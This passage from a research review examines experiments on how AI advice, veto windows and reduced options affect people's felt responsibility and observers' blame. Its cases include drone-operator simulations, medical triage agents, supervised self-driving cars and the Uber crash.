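| Help from the computer | Choices with the lowest expected losses | Mean responsibility rating |
|---|---|---|
| Outline of the danger area | 94.1% | 84 |
| Outline and risk scale | 92.6% | 72 |
| Outline and recommendation | 95.8% | 59 |

The cadets felt reliably less responsible with either the risk scale or the recommendation than with the outline alone. The difference between the scale and the recommendation was not quite significant (*p* = 0.065). Their behaviour changed much less. They attacked in 54 per cent of the dilemmas, and the kind of help did not significantly affect how often. The recommendation led to slightly better choices than the risk scale, but not reliably better ones than the outline alone.

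A machine's advice can therefore weaken people's sense of responsibility even when they decide much as before and every attack still needs their approval. This is good evidence for Cummings's moral buffer, and it doesn't depend on the operator having only a veto.

The ratings have weaknesses, however. Each rating covered 45 decisions, 30 of which posed no dilemma. The cadets tried all three kinds of help, so they could compare them and guess what the experimenters expected. They never learned how many allies their decisions had killed. Nobody would ask them to justify an attack, and having to do so is a large part of what accountability means to an officer.

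### Why the ratings fell and intentional binding did not

Salatino and colleagues also measured intentional binding. A tone followed each confirmed decision after 200, 500 or 800 milliseconds, and the cadets estimated the delay. They underestimated it by about the same amount whatever help they had (*p* = 0.495), even though their responsibility ratings had dropped by 25 points.

Salatino and colleagues suggest that people use social cues and context to judge their own responsibility, and that these may not affect how they perceive time. They also think the three kinds of help may have been too alike to produce different amounts of binding. The criticism by Gutzeit and colleagues offers a simpler explanation. If binding comes mostly from movement and knowing what will follow it, the kind of help should make no difference, because the cadets always pressed a key and heard a tone. The tone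 also sounded whether they had attacked or held fire, so the time estimates measured, at best, a feeling of having caused a tone, whereas the ratings were about the decisions.

Binding was weaker in the dilemmas, where the cadets underestimated the delay by an average of 119 milliseconds, than in the easy trials, where the average was about 146. This would normally mean a weaker sense of agency when lives were at stake, but a flaw in the program may have made some delays more common in one kind of trial than in another. The flaw doesn't affect the comparison between kinds of help, because every block had 15 delays of each length.

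In the same team's follow-up, *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025), cadets again played drone operators, this time with no AI, an aggressive AI or a conservative one. Unlike in the earlier study, binding indicated a stronger sense of agency in the dilemmas than in the easy trials. The AI's advice influenced the cadets' choices in the dilemmas, and they felt less responsible with either AI than with none.

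Agency was higher for hard decisions than for easy ones, while responsibility was lower when cadets decided with an AI than when they decided alone. A cadet could therefore feel more involved in a hard decision than in an easy one, and less responsible for both when a machine had given advice.

The conservative AI's cautious advice lowered cadets' ratings, which suggests that they were not using the machine only as an excuse for attacking. But holding fire led to deaths in the pilot experiment, and if it did here too, cadets might have wanted an excuse for that as well.

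### Four seconds to decide

Operators often have little time to veto, and hurry might weaken their sense of responsibility whether the machine fires by default or waits for approval. Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of time pressure in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, with 36 cadets and officers from the same academy. Participants decided whether to attack a group of enemies when civilians, allies or infrastructure might be at risk. They had either 15 or 4 seconds to decide, with or without an AI's advice. After each decision they saw a picture of a good or bad outcome and rated their responsibility on the same scale from −100 to 100.

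| Condition | Mean responsibility rating |
|---|---|
| Without AI advice | 75.2 |
| With AI advice | 69.1 |
| 15 seconds to decide | 73.3 |
| 4 seconds to decide | 70.8 |

Both differences were statistically significant, but the effect of hurry was tiny, at about 2.4 points on a 200-point scale. In the morally difficult trials it was 3.5 points. If weapon operators react the same way, a short veto window would itself slightly weaken their sense of responsibility.

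In the experiment by Salatino and colleagues, participants had no veto, and if they ran out of time, the program moved on to the next trial. The researchers had expected people in a hurry to rely more on the AI, but they report no effect of either the advice or the deadline on how often participants attacked.

Advice lowered the ratings by only 6 points here, compared with 25 for the recommendation in the pilot, possibly because participants rated each decision just after seeing its outcome, whereas the cadets in the pilot gave their ratings after a whole block. If so, the pilot's larger drop may partly reflect a general impression that the computer had been doing the work.

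### A drone with one option left

The cadets could always overrule the advice, but Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, studied what happens when the machine removes options. They recruited participants online, without requiring drone experience, and analysed the answers of 274 people. Each person oversaw a delivery drone on ten short simulated flights. The stakes were lower than in the cadets' task, since the worst outcome was a crash.

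On every flight, an alarm signalled a problem such as bad weather. Ten seconds later the video stopped and six possible actions appeared. Depending on the group, an AI had left all six available or greyed out all but four, two or one. The participant had seven seconds to choose an available action or reject them all. On the first nine flights the AI always left the correct action available. On the tenth, every action led to a crash, so that every participant would experience at least one crash. Participants then rated their agreement with the statement "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" from 1 to 7.

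People with one option felt less responsible than those in each of the groups with two, four or six options. They also felt less like the cause of the crash. The other three groups did not differ reliably from one another. The number of options had a large overall effect, accounting for about 36 per cent of the variation in the ranked ratings, by a standard conversion of the test statistic (*H* = 98.87).

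The people with one option were also faster and more accurate, as expected, since the AI had left them only the right answer. Cutting the options from six to two did not reduce felt responsibility or reliably improve accuracy.

Participants rejected every action in fewer than 2 per cent of decisions overall, and in about 3 per cent when there was only one action to reject. Faas and colleagues call this a pseudo-choice, because rejecting everything could not solve the drone's problem.

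This study also tested approval rather than veto, since the drone acted on the AI's choice only if a person accepted it. People felt least responsible when the AI proposed a single option for them to accept or reject, which is close to level 5. The result fits Sharkey's distinction between choosing from several targets and approving the only one a program suggests. He made it because he feared that people would stop deliberating in the second case, and Faas and colleagues' experiment suggests that they may also stop feeling responsible.

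A weapon operator with one proposed target still has more choice than these participants did, because holding fire is usually a real alternative. If the computer has mistaken an airliner for a missile, rejecting its proposal saves everyone on board. Captain Rogers on the Vincennes had only one aircraft to consider, but he had a meaningful choice between firing and waiting. Approving a single target may therefore weaken felt responsibility less than approving a single action did in this task.

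Crashes on earlier flights may also have affected the answers. People with several options made more mistakes on the first nine flights, so they had probably seen crashes that a better choice would have prevented. The questionnaire came after all ten flights, and anyone thinking of an earlier crash had good reason to feel responsible, regardless of the number of options on the last flight. Asking about one specified crash, after the same number of earlier crashes in every group, would have avoided this problem.

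If people did answer about the last flight, those with two options felt more responsible than those with one, even though no available action could have saved the drone. Their sense of responsibility would then have depended on the choice they seemed to have, not on any real power to prevent the crash. Faas and colleagues warn that designers may be tempted to offer pseudo-choices. A menu of three useless alternatives might make an operator feel responsible without making anyone safer.

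Cummings argues that accountability shifts to the computer. This experiment shows that people with one option disowned responsibility, but it is unclear whether that responsibility went to the machine. Faas and colleagues write in their abstract that judgements of the AI and its developer did not change between groups. But in their results they report a significant difference in ratings of the system between the groups with one option and six, without giving its direction.

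*Give Me a Choice* (2024), a companion paper on the experiment, reports that people who had a choice felt more autonomous and found the task more meaningful, and that these effects grew over the session. This is a reason to worry about long watches, when an operator may have no decisions to make for hours.

### Triage with a machine that decides

Some of the evidence closest to a veto comes from medicine. Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025) asked 21 people without medical training to play a doctor during a pandemic. They ran the experiment in the Netherlands in February 2021, when people feared hospitals would soon have to ration care. In each round, 16 patients arrived for three intensive-care beds and six ward beds. Participants first assigned the patients alone. In later rounds they received advice from a software agent, divided the patients with it, or watched it assign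 everyone according to guidelines and values they had given it beforehand.

Participants reported a lower moral load when the agent decided alone than in any other round. Moral load meant how hard they found the moral side of the task. They were asked, for example, whether they had made choices they would not want to face in reality. Some of the drop comes from the measure itself, since people who only watched had no choices to make. Moral load also differs from responsibility, since a doctor may be less torn over a decision a machine made and still feel answerable for the patient.

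Participants could not intervene in the autonomous round, so they had no veto. Their role was closer to switching on a weapon and watching it fire. Yet they rated their own control about the same in every round. Van den Bosch and colleagues suspect that one of their questions was flawed because it asked whether care had been well distributed, and people could agree with that without having controlled anything.

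*Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams* (van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues, 2021), an earlier study with a similar task, had only seven participants, but they were health professionals and the researchers interviewed them at length. When the agent only gave advice, many took a disagreement with it as a sign that they should change their minds. One said that "all those other doctors probably know best". Even so, the participants strongly agreed that they felt responsible for the patients' well-being (4.58 out of 5 on average). This counts against the assumption, in Cummings's APACHE example, that a doctor who defers to a computer will also hand over responsibility to it.

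In the next round, the agent proposed which patients it would handle and which it would leave to the professional. Unless the professional overruled this division, the agent decided for the patients it had assigned to itself, which is management by exception applied to who makes the decision. The average rating of responsibility for patients fell to 4.16. All the participants valued the power to overrule the agent, but according to van der Waa and colleagues, they did not feel responsible for its decisions.

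These professionals had something like a veto, and they felt less responsible for what the machine did when they didn't intervene. This is the most direct support for the claim in any of these experiments, but the evidence is very limited. One professional missed that round because of a technical fault, and the ratings of the other six fell by only two or three points in total. Everyone did the rounds in the same order. The professionals also made fewer decisions themselves when they shared the patients with the machine, which might have lowered their ratings under any default.

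In the last round of that study, the agent decided for everyone and nobody could overrule it. The professionals disliked this and again did not feel responsible for its decisions. Being able to overrule the agent seems to have made them more comfortable without making them feel that its decisions were their own.

In *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams*, Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2025) had 72 people supervise simulated firefighting robots. A robot made the less sensitive decisions itself and passed the others to the person, who could take any decision back. One robot passed on 71 per cent of its decisions and the other 19 per cent. People overrode the robots more often when the display explained what might happen under each option, especially in morally sensitive cases.

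Verhagen and colleagues conclude that people take on more moral responsibility when they see the potential consequences. However, they observed people taking over decisions, which is behaviour and not a feeling of responsibility. They also asked participants how responsible they held themselves and the robot, but combined the answers with other measures into a single score for human control, determined by the lowest measure. Responsibility was the lowest in only about 12 per cent of cases, so the score is weak evidence of how responsible anyone felt. The experiment does show that people with a veto will use it when the display gives them a reason to.

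### A real choice or a different default

These results strengthen a rival explanation that the pinball ratings had already suggested. People may feel responsible mainly when they have a real choice, meaning the time, information and authority to decide otherwise, and the default may matter less. In the original pinball experiment, losing the freedom to choose lowered people's sense of agency more than letting the default stand did, though both effects were substantial.

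Experiments on obedience also support the importance of choice. In *Only giving orders?*, people rated their responsibility at 83 per cent when they acted by free choice and about 37 per cent when they acted on orders. They had no machine to blame in either case. Across all conditions, people in the commander's role felt more responsible (65 per cent) than those who carried out the action (52 per cent). The officer who orders a weapon into automatic mode might likewise feel more responsible than the operator watching it.

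But choice alone doesn't explain why the Belgian cadets felt less responsible when they received a recommendation. In every block they had the same two options, the same information about where everyone was and the same 15 seconds, and they could ignore the recommendation without penalty. Faas and colleagues' participants, by contrast, felt no less responsible when an AI ruled out four of their six options.

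The results are easier to reconcile if felt responsibility depends on how much of the judgement is left to the person. Someone choosing between two remaining actions still has to work out which is right. A cadet given a recommendation already has an answer, and one given a risk scale has had the hardest part of the calculation done. This explanation is close to Parasuraman and colleagues' point that a machine can take over the analysis while a person keeps the decision. It is still a conjecture, because the experiments differ in many other ways, including who took part and what they were asked.

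If this is right, requiring a keypress before each launch would add little to an operator's sense of responsibility when the software has already identified the target and chosen the response. Giving the operator independent evidence and a real part in judging it might add more. Neither change would necessarily make the weapon more accurate. In Faas and colleagues' task, people performed best when they had the least to decide, but only because the one option the AI left them was nearly always correct.

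Ratings in a simulation may also miss what operators feel after a real death. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a conceptual paper about people who work with drone swarms, challenges the assumption that distance and reduced control protect them from moral harm. It says operators can feel a sense of moral failure and "tragic remorse" even when they broke no rule and nobody holds them responsible.

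With small changes, the cadets' task could test the default directly. Every participant would have 15 seconds and the same recommendation to attack. When the time ran out, the attack would go ahead in half the blocks but not in the others. The experiment would also vary whether participants saw the allies' positions or only the machine's recommendation. If the default matters most, participants should feel less responsible for attacks they allowed than for attacks they ordered, even with the full display. Felt responsibility should instead fall mainly when the display hides the allies, under either default, if judgement matters most.

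## How observers blame a person who could have intervened

Commanders, investigators and the public also judge an operator who lets a weapon fire at the wrong target, and they may judge differently from the operator. People usually blame others less for failing to prevent harm than for causing it, which suggests that they would blame a supervisor who failed to veto a shot less than an operator who approved one. But the supervisor's duty to stop wrongful shots might cancel that leniency.

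### The nurse and the triage system

*In the loop, out of sync*, presented to the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology in 2026, describes two online experiments with 780 participants in total. Participants read about a hospital where an AI system sorts incoming patients by urgency. The system wrongly gives one patient a low priority, and the patient dies a preventable death. In one version, a nurse has to authorise the system's decisions. In another, the nurse intervenes only when necessary, and in a third, nobody controls the system once it is running. Participants rated the moral responsibility of the system, the nurse, the IT staff who designed it and the hospital board that commissioned it.

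In the first experiment, 260 participants held the nurse about equally responsible whether the nurse authorised the decision or failed to intervene. They held the nurse much less responsible when the nurse was out of the loop, a very large difference of more than 1.39 standard deviations. Responsibility ratings for the IT staff and the board were also similar in the first two versions, but ratings in both versions differed from those in the out-of-the-loop version by more than 0.73 standard deviations. Ratings of the AI system were about the same in all three.

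The experiments could have missed a small difference between authorising and failing to intervene. If the groups were equal in size, the first had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about 0.42 standard deviations. The second, with 520 people, had the same chance of detecting one of about 0.3, and it found the same general pattern. The average omission effect in the meta-analysis was 0.45, which the experiments would probably have detected.

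The second experiment also varied whether the system met two conditions for meaningful human control proposed by the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven. The system must respond to the reasons that the people concerned would consider morally decisive, and its behaviour must be traceable to at least one person who understands its abilities, limits and likely effects. When the system failed these conditions, participants blamed the IT staff and the board more, but did not blame the nurse less. The effect was small, accounting for about 2 per cent of the otherwise unexplained variance in blame for the IT staff and 3 per cent for the board.

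This is the closest anyone has come to comparing how observers assign blame under approval and veto, but the supervisor in the story faced no countdown. People might be more lenient towards a supervisor who had only ten seconds to decide. Each participant also read only one version, and someone who read both might have judged them differently.

*The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* similarly reports that people judged the supervisor of an AI or robot more responsible, and more deserving of punishment, when the system was supervised than when it was completely autonomous.

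However, observers don't necessarily blame a person heavily just because that person's approval was required. Liu and Li (2026), in *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution in a human–AI legal decision*, asked 300 adults about a legal decision that had given too little weight to mitigating information. Participants rated the human reviewer's responsibility at 5.56 out of 7 when the AI only found and organised documents. The rating fell to 4.44 when the AI recommended a decision that the reviewer could inspect and reject, and to 3.87 when the reviewer mainly checked for obvious procedural errors before confirming. The AI's work, the reviewer's authority and the chances to intervene all changed together across the scenarios, so the experiment can't show which of these mattered. But the results suggest that outsiders' judgements of responsibility, like operators' own,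 may depend on how much of the decision was left to the person.

### Wrong interventions and missed ones

A supervisor can make two mistakes: stopping the machine when it was right, or failing to stop it when it was wrong. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018), in *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, separated the two using stories about cars with two drivers, one to drive and the other to watch and intervene if the first made an error. The car with a machine driving and a human watching was the most like a weapon that fires unless someone stops it.

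In the wrong intervention, the machine was steering safely and the human swerved into a pedestrian. In the missed intervention, the machine was heading for a pedestrian and the human did nothing. Participants rated how blameworthy each driver was and how much each had caused the death, and the researchers combined the two ratings on a 100-point scale. In the first study, with 786 people, the human supervisor scored 86.9 for the wrong intervention and 72.7 for the missed one.

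People therefore blamed the supervisor less for failing to intervene, but still blamed them heavily. Part of the 14-point difference might arise because the machine had also made a mistake in the second story. People also tend to blame omissions less than actions. The second study, with 779 people, helps to separate these two explanations because it included a car with a human driver and no machine. That driver received a blame score of 84.5 for swerving into a pedestrian and 75.7 for failing to swerve away from one, a difference of 9 points. The difference was 13 points for a human supervising a machine, so most of the leniency towards supervisors may be leniency towards omissions.

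The second study also shows how blame for failing to swerve changed as the machine took over the driving.

| Who controlled the car | Rating of the human | Rating of the car or its maker |
|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 75.7 | 36.3 |
| Human drove, machine could intervene | 72.8 | 48.5 |
| Machine drove, human could intervene | 70.2 | 59.5 |
| Machine alone | 32.6 | 75.6 |

Observers blamed a human who only supervised nearly as much as one who drove alone. They blamed a passenger with no control less than half as much. The nurse's ratings followed much the same pattern. The study doesn't compare approval with veto, though, because driving a car is different from approving a machine's proposal.

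The published version, Awad and Levine (2020), added stories laid out as realistic newspaper articles and a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans. People again blamed the human more than the machine when both had erred. The gap was only 2.6 points in the representative sample, compared with about 17 in each of the first two studies, so the public may be much less lenient towards machines than those studies suggested.

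The leniency may also occur only when a human and a machine share control. Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, studied cases in driving, medicine and the military in which a human and a machine acted independently. Their 628 participants blamed whichever had broken a norm and were no more lenient toward the machine.

### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) gave a name to the possibility that the nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure they could barely control. The name comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the operator similarly protects the technology's reputation and draws attention away from the people who designed and managed it.

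One of her cases involves a supervisor who could have intervened. In March 2018 an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman crossing the road with her bicycle. A safety driver sat at the wheel to monitor the system and take over in an emergency. The software failed to recognise the pedestrian, and the car's built-in safety features, which would probably have stopped it in time, were switched off whenever Uber's software was driving.

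Video from inside the car showed the safety driver looking down until just before the impact, and news coverage soon focused on the driver. The local police chief said Uber was probably not at fault but did not rule out charges against the driver. A county prosecutor later cleared Uber of criminal liability, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

Elish argues that designers put operators in this position by expecting them to watch a system that rarely needs intervention and then take over at the last moment, which people do badly. But the Uber driver may have had some control over the outcome. There were reports that the driver had been streaming a television programme, and a driver who was watching the road might have braked in time. Elish also chose her cases to illustrate the idea, and she gives a counterexample. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25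 gave patients massive overdoses while indicating to its operators that it had delivered no dose. Press reports blamed the computer. The operators had no way of knowing about the fault, and investigators had already traced it to the manufacturer by the time the accidents became public.

Experimental evidence suggests that people blame operators even when they recognise that the operators had little control. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid* (Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment in which 250 people were told about a car that drove itself for a long time and then asked its driver to take over at once. The driver failed to do so and the car crashed. Participants understood that a distracted driver was less able to prevent the crash, but they did not blame that driver less. They blamed a driver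 whose mind had wandered about as much as one who had chosen to look for a podcast. They also rated the car and its manufacturer more than 50 points below the driver on a 100-point scale of blame. People could similarly blame a weapon supervisor who fails to intervene after watching a quiet screen for hours.

### Sharing a mistake with an AI

Working with an AI may increase a person's share of the responsibility, even in that person's own eyes. In four studies, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, asked 1,801 people about a two-member team that processed bank loans. An audit had found the team responsible for a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants, but the story didn't indicate which member had made it. Participants divided the responsibility on a slider from 0 to 100. In some studies they imagined themselves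 in the team, and in others they judged an employee.

| Whose share participants judged | Partner was an AI | Partner was a human |
|---|---|---|
| Their own (study 1) | 47.8 | 40.8 |
| Their own (study 3) | 58.9 | 48.5 |
| Their own (study 4) | 55.6 | 45.3 |
| Someone else's (study 4) | 64.1 | 55.1 |

In the fourth study, the effect was about as large when people judged their own responsibility as when they judged someone else's, although they held themselves less responsible overall. Nyilasy and colleagues think the effect occurs because people see an AI as less free to choose what it does. In their second study, perceived autonomy accounted for a little under half of the effect.

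The Belgian cadets felt less responsible when a computer advised them than when they decided alone, whereas the bank studies compared working with an AI to working with another person. The findings are compatible, because a person could feel less responsible with an AI than alone but more responsible than with a human colleague. The slider also measured shares of responsibility, so assigning more to the human necessarily assigned less to the AI.

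The participants only imagined making a mistake, and the stories did not compare approval with veto. Nyilasy and colleagues suggest that an explicit approval requirement or a prominent override might change the effect, but they leave this for future research.

### Feeling less answerable than others think

Cummings's moral buffer would shield operators from feeling responsible, while Elish's moral crumple zone exposes them to other people's blame. Giving a supervisor a veto could have both effects. The supervisor might feel that the machine had fired, while others asked why the supervisor hadn't stopped it.

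The evidence for the first half of this mismatch is weak, because it comes mainly from the pinball experiments and a handful of health professionals, not from weapon operators. The second half has better support from the nurse experiments, but their participants were members of the public reading about a hospital. A military board might judge differently, because it knows what the operator could see and how long they had to decide.

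Combining the findings on felt responsibility with those on blame is also risky, because operators in the first set of experiments made decisions and then rated themselves, while the people who blamed the nurse read a story about somebody else. People may judge themselves more leniently than others whatever the rule. In the fourth bank study, participants rated an imagined employee about 8 points more responsible than themselves when the partner was an AI, and about 10 points more when the partner was human. This gap appeared without any veto, and it was no larger with an AI partner.

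To show that a veto creates a mismatch, researchers would have to find a wider gap between operators' and observers' judgments of responsibility under a veto than under approval. Douer and Meyer (2020) used a suitable design in *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation*. In each pair of participants, one worked with an automated system while the other observed, and both assessed that work. Researchers could repeat the study with one group of pairs working under a veto and another under approval.

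### Whether the prospect of blame would help

Supervisors who know that others will hold them answerable may come to feel answerable. A board could ask about every launch under either rule, so a supervisor with a veto has as much reason to expect questions as an operator who approves each shot. But this expectation would help only if supervisors had it before the shot, and someone who thinks of the launch as the machine's decision may not foresee the questions.

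Fear of blame could also make supervisors less willing to veto. Suppose a supervisor wants only to avoid blame, and expects it to match the ratings in the first car study. If *p* is the probability that the machine is wrong, the expected blame is 72.7 × *p* for letting it fire and 86.9 × (1 − *p*) for stopping it. Stopping it carries less expected blame only if *p* is above 54 per cent. Such a supervisor would let the countdown run even if they thought there was a 30 per cent chance that the target was an airliner.

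A military setting might raise that threshold further. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* describes a study where a drone pilot could launch a strike that endangered a child, or cancel it and risk a terrorist attack. People blamed the human pilot far more for cancelling than for launching. Awad and Levine warn that drivers may learn not to correct a machine's mistakes so that the machine gets the blame. In the omission game, more players let the timer run out when a bystander could punish them.

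What supervisors expect to be blamed for therefore matters as much as whether they expect blame. Much as Skitka and colleagues did with their participants, a navy could require supervisors to justify how they checked each track, whether they stopped the shot or allowed it. Supervisors would then have less to gain from letting the time for a veto run out.
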